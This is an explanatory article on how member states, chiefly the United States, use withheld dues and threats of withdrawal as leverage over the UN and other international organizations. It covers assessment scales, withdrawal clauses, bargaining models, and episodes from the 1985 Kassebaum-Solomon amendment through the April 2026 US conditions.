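# Withdrawal threats and unpaid dues as leverage over international organizations

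## How members pay for international organizations and how they leave them

An international organization is a body that states create by treaty and pay for together. The United Nations (UN), founded in 1945, gets almost all its money from its 193 members. A government that pays a large share of such a budget can exert pressure that small contributors cannot, by withholding payment, threatening to leave, or leaving. The United States, historically the largest contributor to the UN and its related bodies, has tried all three since the 1980s. How much pressure each tactic exerts depends on rules about money and membership, most of which date from the 1940s.

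The UN system includes fifteen specialized agencies, among them the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO). Each is legally independent, with its own constitution, members and budget, so a state can leave UNESCO or the WHO and keep its seat at the UN.

### Assessed and voluntary contributions

Assessed contributions are dues that a member is legally bound to pay. Article 17 of the United Nations Charter provides that the organization's expenses "shall be borne by the Members as apportioned by the General Assembly", the body in which every member sits. Dues pay for the UN's regular budget (its staff, headquarters and main organs), most peacekeeping, and the core work of the specialized agencies. A state accepts this obligation when it joins, so not paying breaches a treaty. The US government itself once argued this in a submission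 to the International Court of Justice before the court's 1962 opinion on peacekeeping costs, writing, "The language of Article 17 is mandatory" (quoted in Chen 2024, *The Liquidity Crisis at the United Nations*).

Voluntary contributions are sums that a government chooses to give, often earmarked for a specific purpose. The UN Children's Fund and the World Food Programme rely mainly on these contributions, so their budgets rise and fall with donors' decisions.

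Large contributors differ in how they divide their money between assessed and voluntary contributions. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, who favours using US money to force reform on the UN, told Congress in April 2026 that the United States paid UN organizations $3.2 billion in assessed contributions in 2024 and $11 billion in voluntary ones, while China paid $2.2 billion in assessed contributions and only $265 million in voluntary ones (Schaefer 2026, *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations*). The United States could therefore have withheld roughly three-quarters of its money without breaching any legal duty. For the UN refugee agency, the International Organization for Migration and the World Food Programme, US funding made up more than half of all government contributions in 2024.

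Many members also pay late, despite their legal duty to pay. Regular-budget dues must be paid in full within 30 days of receiving the bill, but the United Nations (2026) lists only 55 members that met the deadline of 8 February 2026. By 1 October, 143 had paid in full and 50 had not. The UN charges no penalty for ordinary lateness. Unpaid dues count as arrears only after 31 December of the year in which they fell due, according to *Status of U.S. Contributions and Arrears* (1999), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress.

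### The scale of assessments

The scale of assessments is the table that fixes each member's percentage of the regular budget. The General Assembly revises it every three years on the principle of capacity to pay. The calculation begins with each country's gross national income and lowers that figure for countries with heavy external debt. A second relief goes to countries whose income per head falls below the average for all members. Under the UN General Assembly resolution that governs 2025 to 2027, this relief equals 80% of the gap:

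counted income = Y × (1 − 0.8 × (T − y) / T)

Here Y is national income after debt relief, y is income per head, and T is the average income per head. A country whose income per head is half the average has a gap of 50%, so the formula cuts the income that counts towards its dues by 40%.

Fixed limits then override the formula. No member pays less than 0.001% of the budget, none of the least developed countries pays more than 0.01%, and no member pays more than 22%. Since the percentages must add up to 100, every reduction for one member raises the bill of others. The 22% ceiling has stood since 2001, and Chen points out that the United States is the only country that benefits from it. The largest payer therefore already pays less than its income would imply. Schaefer counts more than two-thirds of the membership as paying less than their share of world income because of the reliefs and ceilings.

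On the current scale the United States pays 22%, China 20.0% and Japan 6.9%, nearly half the budget between them. For 2026 the Assembly appropriated $3,450,426,300, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The US share comes to

0.22 × $3,450,426,300 = $759,093,786,

or about $759 million. A member at the floor owes $34,504, one part in 22,000 of the American sum.

Members' actual bills differ somewhat from their assessed percentages. The UN deducts an internal tax from its employees' salaries and credits the proceeds to members. If a country also taxes those salaries, the UN refunds the employees and charges the cost to that country. A UN assessment document for 2025 shows a deduction of about $72.8 million from the American credit for this reason.

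Peacekeeping has a separate scale. It gives poorer countries larger discounts and makes the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) cover the difference. The US peacekeeping rate is 26.15%, but a 1994 law limits US payments to 25% unless Congress lifts the cap. Schaefer puts US dues for both budgets in 2026 at about $2.2 billion.

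### Who adopts the budget

Article 18 of the UN Charter gives each member of the General Assembly one vote, regardless of how much it pays, and requires a two-thirds majority of members present and voting to decide budgetary questions. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, by contrast, members' votes increase with their financial stakes.

The Assembly rarely votes on the budget as a whole. Its members bargain in the Fifth Committee, the Assembly's committee for money and administration, until no one objects strongly enough to force a vote. Consensus has been the norm since the late 1980s, after a 1986 resolution called for "the broadest possible agreement" in the committee. Members can still dislike parts of a budget they accept. When the Assembly adopted the 2026 budget without a vote, it had just rejected two amendments by recorded vote (United Nations, 2025). A Russian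 amendment on money for certain Human Rights Council resolutions failed by 84 to 14 with 53 abstentions, and a Cuban amendment on the Secretary-General's adviser on the responsibility to protect failed by 80 to 20 with 52 abstentions. The Assembly also voted on the scale itself in December 2024, adopting *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (UN General Assembly, 2024) by 157 to 5 with 2 abstentions.

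American politicians have complained about this arrangement for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025), a briefing by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, records the worry that the United States provides "the bulk" of the money while having little influence over the budget. "The bulk" is imprecise, because the US share of 22% is the largest but well short of a majority. The worry about influence has a basis in the voting rule. Schaefer calculates that the United States owes more for the regular and peacekeeping budgets together than 184 other members combined. With all 193 members voting, a two-thirds majority is 129 states, so countries that together pay less than the United States could pass a budget over its objection.

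That has remained mostly theoretical. Chen judges that the practice of deciding by consensus helps keep the Assembly from making budget decisions over US objections. But the Charter does not guarantee consensus, and a large payer that refuses to join it may face a vote and lose. Other American policymakers still defend the high assessment as a mark of leadership that encourages others to pay.

### Why a US promise to pay depends on Congress

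American diplomats can join the consensus on a UN budget, but under the US Constitution only Congress can appropriate the money to pay the US share. The UN Participation Act of 1945 provides the general authority to contribute, and annual spending acts provide the money. The Congressional Research Service's 2018 report *U.S. Funding to the United Nations System* describes the two main accounts. One covers dues to the UN regular budget, the specialized agencies and other organizations, and the other covers peacekeeping. Congress generally puts a lump sum into each, based on estimates of what the United States will owe.

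Congress can appropriate less than the United States is billed, or attach conditions. The spending act for 2026 barred the government from committing 10% of the funds for certain UN bodies until the Secretary of State reports that they are taking steps such as opening their audits and protecting whistleblowers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). Even money that Congress has appropriated may not be paid. Congress provides it in lump sums, which gives the executive branch wide discretion over how to divide it. The executive branch can also delay a transfer or ask Congress to take the money back. In July 2025, at the President's request, Congress cancelled $201.8 million from the account for general dues and $361.2 million from the peacekeeping account.

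Payment is further delayed because, since the early 1980s, the United States has paid its regular-budget dues for each calendar year from the funds of the fiscal year that begins that October. The money for dues that fall due in early 2026 therefore becomes available in October at the earliest, even if nobody in Washington objects to paying. None of this changes the debt under international law, but an American negotiator who promises payment in return for a reform depends on two branches of government to deliver it later.

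### How a member leaves

Treaties have different rules on withdrawal. The UN Charter has an article on expelling members, but its drafters deliberately included none on withdrawal, so the Charter sets no procedure for leaving. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had let members leave on two years' notice, and the drafters wanted to avoid similar departures. A law article, *Termination of Membership in the United Nations* (1960), reconstructs the debate at the 1945 San Francisco conference. Uruguay proposed to forbid withdrawal. Opponents answered that some legislatures might refuse to ratify a permanent commitment, and that amendments to the Charter could bind states that had voted against them. The conference dropped the proposal, and the delegates agreed that members would have a right to leave unless the text expressly took it away. They also adopted a declaration that treated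 withdrawal as a step for exceptional circumstances.

In January 1965, Indonesia announced by letter that it was withdrawing from the United Nations "at this stage and under the present circumstances". In September 1966, it said by telegram that it would "resume full cooperation". According to the United Nations' *Indonesia*, the General Assembly took note of the decision and its President invited the Indonesian representatives to take their seats. Indonesia did not have to apply for membership again.

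UNESCO's constitution allows a member to withdraw by giving notice to the Director-General, and the exit takes effect on 31 December of the following year. The waiting period therefore ranges from one year for notice given at the end of December to almost two years for notice given in early January. Withdrawal does not cancel what the member owes on the day it leaves.

The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but a 1948 joint resolution of Congress accepted membership on the understanding that the United States "reserves its right to withdraw from the Organization on a one ...". Bosi, in *Can the US Leave the WHO*, treats this reservation as setting the country apart from other members. The resolution adds that American financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year", but Just Security reports that the legal effect of this condition is still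 disputed. Bosi writes that when other states have considered themselves to have left, the WHO has tended to treat them as inactive members.

The table lists these rules alongside the clauses of some other organizations. *Termination of Membership in the United Nations* quotes those clauses in their original wording.

| Organization | When exit takes effect | Condition about money |
|---|---|---|
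| League of Nations | Two years after notice | All obligations fulfilled by the time of withdrawal |
| United Nations | No rule | No rule |
| UNESCO | 31 December of the year after notice | Debts survive the exit |
| WHO | No rule; one year after notice for the United States alone | US obligations met for the current fiscal year |
| Food and Agriculture Organization | One year after notice, which a member may give only after four years | Dues paid up to and including the financial year after notice |
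| International Civil Aviation Organization | One year after the US government, which keeps the treaty, receives notice | None in the clause |
| IMF | The day the Fund receives notice | Settlement of accounts afterwards |

The IMF's rules also give the Fund leverage over its members. If a member fails to meet its obligations, the Fund may bar it from using the Fund's resources and, if the failure persists for a reasonable period, require it to withdraw. A state that wants to borrow therefore has something to lose by defaulting, unlike a state that only wants to speak in the UN General Assembly.

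### Withholding, threatening to leave, and leaving

Withholding means deliberately not paying some or all dues while remaining a member. A state that withholds keeps its seat, its part in budget negotiations and, for a long time, its vote. At the UN, the Charter's only sanction for non-payment is Article 19, under which a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the preceding two full years. GAO noted that such a member can still vote in the Security Council. A member can also withhold selectively, for instance by deducting its share of the cost of a programme it dislikes. The unpaid sum remains a debt, so the member saves money permanently only if the organization later writes it off. Ending voluntary contributions creates no debt and does not affect a member's vote.

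A member that threatens to leave keeps all its legal rights. An informal threat, made in a speech or a private meeting, has no deadline, so the government can quietly drop it. A withdrawal notice is more serious because it starts the waiting period. Until that period ends, the state remains a member with a seat and a vote, continues to owe dues, and can still revoke the notice under general treaty law. At UNESCO, the other members have at least a year to offer concessions or find other money. Withdrawal from the IMF takes effect as soon as the notice arrives, so any bargaining has to happen before then.

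A member loses its rights on the day its exit takes effect, including its vote, its seat on governing bodies and its claim to any services reserved for members. It stops incurring new dues but still owes any old ones. It can no longer put pressure on the organization by withholding dues or threatening to leave, though it can still bargain over its unpaid debts and the terms on which it might return.

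## What makes a threat to leave or stop paying credible

A government can easily threaten to leave an organization or stop paying its dues, but whether the threat wins anything depends on what the other members think the government will do if they refuse its demands. The threat is credible when carrying it out would leave the government no worse off than backing down.

### Exit and voice

Much of the research on this subject starts from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman's book about how people react when a firm or organization gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. As the financial journalist Lowenstein (2025) retells it, the idea grew out of Hirschman's time in Nigeria. The railways there ran badly, yet few people demanded reform, because the freight customers with the strongest complaints had switched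 to private truckers. Hirschman also noticed that the railways could afford to lose those customers, since the state covered their deficits.

Easy exit weakens voice, because the people most likely to complain leave first. But as Lowenstein points out, voice also needs some possibility of exit, even if nobody mentions leaving. A manager can safely ignore complaints from people who have nowhere else to go. Hirschman's third term, loyalty, is the attachment that keeps members inside long enough to try complaining.

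*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025), a study of nearly 500 exits since 1914, finds that governments often leave after debate, votes and backroom deals have failed to get them what they want. It describes exit as brinkmanship, in which a dissatisfied government moves towards leaving to show the others that losing a member could be worse for them than changing the institution.

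### What leaving costs each side

Slapin (2007), in *Exit Costs, Veto Rights, and Integration*, shows that the option to leave can be a weakness for the state that holds it, as well as the source of power that many scholars take it to be. In his model, two states bargain over how closely to cooperate, from 0 (no cooperation) to 1 (full integration). One state is keen on integration and the other, the laggard, wants only a little. Each state loses more the further the outcome lies from the point it prefers. If the laggard leaves, each state can follow its own preferred policy, but both face other harms, such as a damaged reputation or angry voters at home.

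The keen state first proposes its preferred point. The laggard can accept the proposal or demand a veto. If it demands a veto, the keen state either stands firm or backs down, and the laggard then decides whether to stay.

Suppose the keen state's preferred point is 1 and the laggard's is 0.2. If the keen state stands firm, staying costs the laggard 0.8, the distance between the two points, so it leaves if its cost of exit is below 0.8. If the keen state backs down, the veto holds the outcome at 0.4, where the laggard is exactly as well off as with no cooperation. Staying then costs it 0.2, so it stays if its cost of exit is above 0.2. Backing down costs the keen state 0.6. The laggard therefore gets its way when

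0.2 < laggard's cost of exit < 0.8, and keen state's cost of losing it > 0.6.

Nobody believes a threat to leave from a state that wants less integration (the laggard) if exit would hurt it too much, but a laggard that would lose too little by leaving will go even after winning the concession. The laggard is in the worst position when its exit would hurt it badly and hardly hurt the state that wants more integration. That state can then insist on full integration and tell the laggard to accept or leave, and the laggard ends up worse off than it was with no cooperation.

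Slapin illustrates the argument with Britain's dealings with the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Britain joined the Community in 1973, and in 1974 a new Labour government threatened to leave unless the other members renegotiated its terms. It later declared that it had won significant concessions and campaigned to stay in. The threat failed in 1978, during talks on a European monetary system, when Germany and France called Britain's bluff and said they would exclude it from the new arrangement unless it gave way.

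Margaret Thatcher reduced Britain's payments to the Community budget by threatening to veto other Community business, rather than to leave, until the others agreed to a rebate. In 1984 they granted one of about two-thirds. They could have integrated further without Britain, but Slapin suggests that they preferred to preserve the veto because they expected to need it themselves, Germany over monetary union and France over farm subsidies. His evidence is thin, since he infers their motives from the issues then under negotiation. But the case does show that a member can win money by staying and obstructing. In an organization where a large payer has no veto, withholding dues is the nearest equivalent.

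### What a member can get elsewhere

How much a member loses by leaving depends partly on its outside option, which is what it can obtain on its own or elsewhere. Lipscy argues in *Renegotiating the World Order* that this varies with the kind of work an organization does. Many donors, large or small, public or private, can distribute development aid effectively, so a government unhappy with one aid organization can spend the money itself or give it to another. Financial crises are harder to manage separately because a lender needs large sums at short notice, information about banks around the world, and broad membership to give it political cover when it imposes unpopular conditions on borrowers.

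Lipscy concludes that organizations with many competitors must adjust to dissatisfied members or lose them, while those with few can resist change for decades. His main comparison is between Japan's campaigns for influence at the IMF and the World Bank. In 1980 Japan had the world's second-largest economy but ranked fifth in voting power at the IMF, he notes in the Stanford News Service's *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*. Japanese officials demanded more votes, more Japanese staff and more recognition for their ideas about development at both institutions, and threatened to withhold contributions otherwise. Japan achieved its aims much faster at the World Bank, which lends for development.

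The comparison is useful because the same country made similar demands of two organizations founded at the same 1944 conference. But two organizations are a small sample, and they differ in more than the competition they face. Lipscy's 2015 journal article, *Explaining Institutional Change*, tests the theory on the same pair.

The United States won a change in the voting rules of the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries, by threatening to withdraw funding, according to an example from Lipscy reported by Stanford News Service. A dissatisfied state can also create an alternative to an existing organization, as China did with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which lends alongside the older development banks.

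### A model of the bargain

A small model can bring these arguments together. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and does not come from any of the works above. Let B be the value of membership to a state in one year, D its dues, O the value of what it could get outside, and C the cost of leaving. A threat to leave is credible when

O − C > B − D.

The other members have two things to check before they concede. Losing the member must cost them more than the concession would. The concession must also be valuable enough to keep the member. If it is worth X to the member, that second condition is

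B + X − D ≥ O − C.

Suppose membership is worth 100 to a state and dues are 80, so staying is worth 20. The state could get 50 outside but would lose 20 by leaving, so leaving is worth 30, more than staying, and the threat is credible. A concession worth 15 to the state would raise the value of staying to 35. If the other members would lose 40 by making that concession and 60 if the state left, they should concede. The table shows how changing one number at a time can make the threat fail.

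| Case | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Value of staying with the concession | Cost of concession to others | Cost to others if the member leaves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat works | 20 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 60 | Others concede, member stays |
| Bluff: leaving costs the member 35 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 40 | 60 | Others refuse, member stays |
| Price too high: concession costs others 70 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 70 | 60 | Others refuse, member leaves |
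| Member leaves anyway: concession is worth only 5 to it | 20 | 30 | 25 | 40 | 60 | Others refuse, member leaves |

Britain's position in 1978 resembles the bluff. A 1926 dispute at the League of Nations, which Lipscy recounts, looks more like a demand that was too great. Brazil and Spain announced that they would leave because the League planned to give Germany a permanent seat on its Council but refused to give them one. The permanent members offered a lesser compromise, seats that Brazil and Spain could keep indefinitely if the Assembly kept electing them. Both rejected it. Brazil left for good, but Spain later withdrew its notice.

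The last case in the table covers governments that no acceptable concession would persuade to stay. Burundi left the International Criminal Court in 2017 after the court began investigating human rights abuses there. In Khan's 2025 interview, *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book "Exit from International Organizations"*, Vabulas says that states that actually leave are often trying to escape accountability. To keep such a member, the court would have to give up the investigations it was created to conduct.

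Domestic politics can produce the same result. When a threat to leave is popular at home, the government loses less by carrying it out. That makes the threat more credible, but it also means the other members must concede more to keep the government from leaving. In the example, leaving is worth 10 more than staying, so any concession worth at least 10 is enough. If leaving had no downside for the government, the concession would have to be worth 30. A government whose supporters would reward it for leaving might demand more than the other members could offer.

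In the model, a successful threat can win only a limited amount, because the other members need only make staying as good as leaving. If 10 is enough for that, a state that demands 15 may get 10. If everyone knew all the numbers, the others could offer 10 before anyone made a threat. *Insuring the weak*, a working paper on the right to leave by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, similarly finds that with full information, the majority limits its demands in advance to prevent exit, and a bluff gains nothing.

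Only the government threatening to leave knows how much it would mind leaving. It has reason to exaggerate its willingness to go, and other members have reason to discount what it tells them. Steps that could hurt the government, such as a formal withdrawal notice, are more convincing than speeches. Leaving can do a country substantial harm. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that political risk firms are more likely to downgrade countries that leave, that other states are less likely to sign treaties with them, and that the departing countries are less likely to win temporary seats on the UN Security Council. That last penalty cannot deter the United States, which has a permanent seat.

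The consequences of a concession are also hard to estimate, because seeing a threat work may encourage other members to make their own. Members may therefore refuse a demand that would do little harm if granted only once. Expectations about the future also matter to the dissatisfied member. Vabulas told Khan that declining powers are more likely to withdraw, because they have more bargaining power now than they will have later.

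### Why withholding costs less than leaving

A state that withholds dues keeps its seat and saves money, at least for a time. For the same state, membership is worth 100 and dues are 80. If it withholds half its dues and the organization carries on as before, it pays 40 and nets 60, compared with 20 if it pays in full and 30 if it leaves. Withholding would be worse than paying in full only if the penalties exceeded 40. A threat to withhold can therefore be credible even when the state would not carry out a threat to leave.

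More generally, withholding a fraction w of dues is worthwhile when

w × D > P,

where P is everything the state loses by not paying. This includes damage to its reputation, any loss of voting rights, and any services it values that the organization has to cut for lack of money. At the UN, Article 19 raises P only once arrears are large.

Withholding dues has less advantage for a state that expects to pay later, because unpaid dues remain a debt and the state gains only a delay. A state that values the organization's work also harms itself if its missing payments force cuts. If it saves 40 by withholding but loses 50 from the resulting cuts, it is worse off. A government that wants the programmes to continue therefore has less reason to withhold than one that wants them closed. Stopping voluntary contributions can damage programmes in the same way.

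Withholding dues also puts less pressure on other members than leaving does. They lose the member's money, but they keep its participation and can hope for payment later. How much the loss hurts depends on the size of the member's share and whether anyone else makes up the difference.

### The budget gap

Let s be the member's share of the budget and r the replacement rate, the fraction of the lost money that other payers or reserves make up within a stated time. The budget gap is the part of the budget that remains unfunded:

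budget gap = s × (1 − r).

If a member that pays 22% of an organization's budget stops paying and nobody replaces the money, the budget gap is 22%. If a member that pays 8% stops and others replace half, the gap is 4%. Others would have to replace about 82% of the larger payer's contribution to reduce its gap to 4%. The two shares are based on the United States' payments to UNESCO, which were about 22% of the regular budget in 2011 and 8% of the total budget in 2025.

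The period matters because replacing the money takes time. Reserves can cover salaries within days, while other governments may need a new budget before they can give more. The same lost contribution can leave a gap of 22% in the first month and a much smaller one two years later. If the member withholds only part of its dues, s is the unpaid part as a share of the budget, so a member that owes 22% of the budget and withholds half of that leaves a gap of 11% before any replacement.

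Losing a member can be expensive for the others even if the funding gap is small. To fully replace a member that paid 22% of the total, the remaining members would have to increase their own payments by 22/78, or about 28%, and the organization's work would then continue unharmed. In the model, the others' loss when a member leaves includes both the unfunded work and the extra payments. The remaining members can weaken a threat in advance with reserves and promises from other payers, which make a sudden gap less frightening. State money protected the Nigerian railways in the same way when their customers left.

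### Why majority voting often comes with a right to leave

Founders of an organization can make leaving easier by writing a withdrawal clause into its treaty. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans (2024), in *Insuring the Weak*, argue that such clauses protect states that expect to lose votes, and that a right to leave and a right to veto are substitutes. The working-paper version covers 264 organizations founded since the 1940s. Withdrawal clauses appear in 39 of the 94 that decide by unanimity (41%), 70 of the 122 that decide by majority with equal votes (57%), and 37 of the 48 that give some members more votes than others (77%).

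Daßler and colleagues explain the pattern with another bargaining model. Suppose a weak state gains 10 from belonging to an organization, but would lose 6 through legal disputes and damage to its reputation if it left without a legal right to do so. The majority could adopt policies that harmed the state by up to 16 before it preferred to leave. At that point it would be 6 worse off than if it had never joined, so a government that foresaw this would stay out. If the state could leave freely, it would do so once the harm exceeded 10, so membership could never leave it worse off than staying out. With a veto, it could block the policies and keep the full 10. The majority prefers to offer a right to leave rather than a veto, because it can then still adopt some policies the weak state dislikes.

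This reasoning was familiar when the IMF was founded. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, a 2025 summary of research by the same three political scientists, quotes an adviser to the US State Department in 1944, who argued that small countries' ability to withdraw "acts as a brake" on members with more votes.

The statistical evidence fits the theory. After controlling for subject area, differences in members' power and other features, the working paper predicts a withdrawal clause in almost 70% of organizations that don't require unanimity and about 40% of those that do. That analysis covers only 171 organizations because of missing data. Founders also choose the voting rule and the withdrawal clause together, so Daßler and colleagues claim only an association between them. Many organizations are exceptions, including the WHO, which decides by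 majority and has no withdrawal clause.

In this theory, a state is weak if the others can outvote it, however rich it is. A country that pays a fifth of the budget but has one vote among nearly 200 can therefore be weak in the same way as a small country at the IMF. According to the working paper, main donors in this position have a record of demanding a veto or leaving. *How Negative Institutional Power Moderates Contestation* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Kruck, 2024) finds across twelve case studies that a dissatisfied power's ability to block decisions affects whether it fights an institution from inside or outside. A right to leave that reassures small states about joining can thus also strengthen the largest payer, whose exit would leave the biggest gap in the budget.

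## Trading unpaid dues for concessions: the United States and the United Nations

Since 1985, the US Congress has repeatedly passed laws that withhold part of the country's UN dues until the organization makes certain changes. The other members have accepted some of the demands, usually in a weaker form. They would probably have made some of these changes without pressure.

### Consensus budgeting, 1985 to 1986

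In the mid-1980s the United States was billed for 25% of the UN's regular budget but had only one vote in the Assembly that set it. In August 1985 Congress passed the Kassebaum-Solomon amendment, named after Senator Nancy Kassebaum and Representative Gerald Solomon. According to the Congressional Research Service, the amendment required the United States to cut its contribution to 20% unless the UN gave major contributors more say in the budget process. Congress cannot change what the UN bills the United States, so this was a threat to leave a fifth of each bill unpaid. Carrying it out would have posed little immediate risk, because with constant dues the debt would have taken ten years to reach the Article 19 limit of two years' dues.

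The amendment called for votes on budget questions in proportion to contributions, much as in the IMF. The other members did not agree to this. It would have required amending the UN Charter, which takes approval by two-thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Instead, in December 1986 the Assembly passed the resolution that made consensus the usual way to settle the budget, and every member kept an equal vote.

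The threat seems to have helped, since the resolution came sixteen months after the law and dealt with the same complaint. But the other members gave up little by making the concession, since it cost them no money and consensus gave each of them more power to hold up a budget it disliked. That power worked against the United States fourteen years later, when it needed the agreement of the countries whose dues would rise if its own fell.

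### The 25% cap and the growth of arrears

Congress also objected to the American share of peacekeeping costs. The 1994 law that caps US peacekeeping payments at 25% did not bind the UN, which went on billing the United States for about 31%. The difference became debt:

new debt each year = (assessed rate − 25%) × peacekeeping budget

The UN billed the United States for 31 percent of peacekeeping costs, but US law capped payments at 25 percent, so $60 million went unpaid for every $1 billion the UN spent. Richard Holbrooke, then the US ambassador to the UN, blamed the arrears problem on this six-point gap at a press conference that the State Department published as *Transcript* (2000). Only a lower assessment or a change in US law, not better management at the UN, could have closed the gap.

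By the UN's count, the United States owed about $1.3 billion at the end of 1998. Washington's figure was lower, partly because it did not accept debts for items it had refused to pay for on policy grounds. The disagreement affected the later bargain, because a payment that Washington regarded as settling its debts would still leave a large sum on the UN's books.

### The Helms-Biden law

In November 1999 Congress offered to pay much of the debt in return for reforms. Senator Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and Senator Joe Biden, its senior Democrat, had negotiated the terms. The law authorized $926 million in three payments, part of it for international organizations other than the UN. Even if all of it had gone to the UN, about $370 million of the debt the UN claimed would have remained.

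| Payment | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| $100 million | The US government certifies that the UN has not infringed American sovereignty, for example by taxing Americans, creating a standing army or charging interest on arrears |
| $582 million | The General Assembly lowers the ceiling on regular-budget dues to 22% and the US share of peacekeeping to 25%, and the UN moves disputed US debts to a separate account |
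| $244 million | The UN and several specialized agencies adopt management reforms, including independent inspectors and limits on budget growth |

The first set of conditions was easy to meet because it mostly prohibited things the UN was not doing. The payment tied to those conditions helped the United States keep its General Assembly vote in 1999. The second payment made up 63% of the total and depended on the demands that would cost other members the most. Washington would provide $107 million of it by cancelling debt the UN owed the United States, rather than in cash.

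The law strengthened the American negotiators because they could truthfully say that they had no power to accept less than Congress had specified. But it also made their promises less valuable, because they could not guarantee that Congress would release the money if the UN met most but not all of the conditions.

### The December 2000 deal

Holbrooke's team spent the first half of 2000 persuading other countries to put the peacekeeping scale on the agenda, and the second half negotiating a new scale. Meanwhile, resistance to a lower US share of the regular budget grew. Countries that had promised support withdrew it when they saw that they might have to make up the difference. Holbrooke quoted the European Union's refrain: "We don't want to pay more so you can pay less."

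Many governments had also already passed their national budgets for 2001 on the assumption that the United States would pay 25%. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, solved that problem by offering $34 million to cover the three percentage points of the 2001 UN budget that the United States would no longer pay. He made the offer conditional on a deal, and American diplomats initially kept his name secret. Aita (2000) explained in *Reformed UN Dues Scale "a Tremendous Achievement," Holbrooke Says* that the UN cannot accept private money for members' dues, so Turner would pay the US government, which would then pay the UN. Some countries, including Canada, gave up their share of his money so that others could have more.

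Turner's gift replaced all the lost money for one year, which gave governments time to include higher dues in their next budgets. From 2002, the other members had to cover the full amount.

Negotiators reached agreement on 22 December, and the General Assembly approved it the next day without a vote. The US share of the regular budget fell from 25% to 22%. Its share of peacekeeping costs fell from about 31% to about 27%, with further reductions due over the following two years.

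China's share of the regular budget rose from 0.995% to 1.55%, and its peacekeeping share to about 1.94%. Russia volunteered to pay more than its economic statistics required. South Korea faced the largest increase over time and asked to spread it over several years. Japan's share of the regular budget fell from 19% to 18%, according to Aita.

The new peacekeeping scale sorted countries into ten levels, mainly by income per head. The poorest received a 90% discount on their regular rate, and countries with incomes above $9,594 per head generally received none. Israel, Cyprus, Malta, Hungary and Slovenia agreed to give up their discounts at once, although they could have kept them under the old system.

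The other members had a financial reason to accept. The regular-budget change would cost them about $34 million a year. On the day of the deal, the Assembly also approved budgets of up to $1.163 billion for three peacekeeping missions, and covering another four percentage points of that sum would cost them about $47 million. The $582 million payment would therefore cover about seven years of the combined extra cost of roughly $81 million a year, or fewer years if the other missions were included. But the United States already owed the money, so the other members were agreeing to pay more to collect a debt.

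Australia's representative, who also spoke for Canada and New Zealand, described the deal as a bargain in which the largest contributor would pay its arrears in exchange for the lower ceiling, according to the United Nations' *Assembly Approves New Scale of Assessments* (2000). The European Union wanted to make the American promise binding. Holbrooke refused, arguing that an Assembly resolution could not override Congress's constitutional power over spending. The Assembly settled for a clause promising to review the ceiling at the end of 2003 in light of the state of arrears. Holbrooke said that Biden's public promise to seek flexibility in the Senate also helped.

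The deal left one major demand unmet. The Helms-Biden law required the US share of peacekeeping costs to fall to 25%, but the Assembly had cut it only to about 27%. Congress relaxed the condition in 2001 and released the $582 million. It also lifted the 25% cap for most of the following years, then let it take effect again from 2017.

Arrears then began to grow the same way they had in the 1990s. The US peacekeeping rate was 28.4% in 2015 and the peacekeeping budget for 2015–16 was $8.3 billion, according to Yeo's *U.S. Accountability at the United Nations* (2026), congressional testimony by the president of the Better World Campaign, an advocacy group that supports US funding of the UN. With a rate and budget of that size, the cap leaves about $282 million a year unpaid. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States already owed nearly $3 billion for the regular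 budget, peacekeeping and tribunals, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

The 22% ceiling that Washington won in return for a payment toward its arrears is still in place, even though the United States has since built up new arrears.

### What pressure won and what income growth would have changed anyway

The regular scale was due for revision in 2000 regardless of what Congress did, and the lower US ceiling explains only about 7% of China's increase, on a rough estimate. If the three points that the United States gave up had fallen on all other members in proportion to their existing dues, each would have paid 3/75, or 4%, more. China's share would then have risen from 0.995% to about 1.035%, but it actually rose to 1.55%. China's economic growth, other changes to the formula and bargaining account for the rest of the increase.

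National income cannot explain the three-point reduction in the American share to 22%, because the old ceiling already held the share below the level that income would imply. Australia's representative called the ceiling a political element of the scale rather than a technical one. The reduction is the best evidence that withholding won something, since neither the income figures nor the other members' interests justified it. The gain has also grown with the budget, and three percentage points of the 2026 regular budget are worth about $104 million a year.

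The evidence on peacekeeping is mixed. The old arrangement dated from 1973 and still gave deep discounts to some countries that had since become rich. Holbrooke said that everyone had agreed for months that reform was necessary. Yet the Americans needed six months of lobbying to start a review. Their pressure probably affected when the reform happened and how much of the saving went to the United States, even if some reform would eventually have come without it.

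The effect of withholding is hard to separate from the effect of the diplomacy that accompanied it. Holbrooke's delegation made the new scale of dues its main priority for 17 months, and a private donor paid for the transition. Holbrooke also credited the fear of failure, since the UN risked missing its budget deadline for the first time. The unpaid money gave other members a reason to bargain, but Congress had withheld dues for years before they agreed to anything.

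### The conditions of April 2026

In April 2026 the United States again set conditions for paying its debts, which by then exceeded $4 billion. Devex, a global development news organization, reported that Washington had circulated two diplomatic notes calling for nine "quick-hit" reforms before it would release more money. Reuters' account of the report, published in The Straits Times as *US conditions for paying UN dues include China curbs, report says*, names five. Al Majalla's *US call for UN "reform" reveals its China anxieties* counts eight in the magazine's copy of one of the notes. The ninth may be in the other note.

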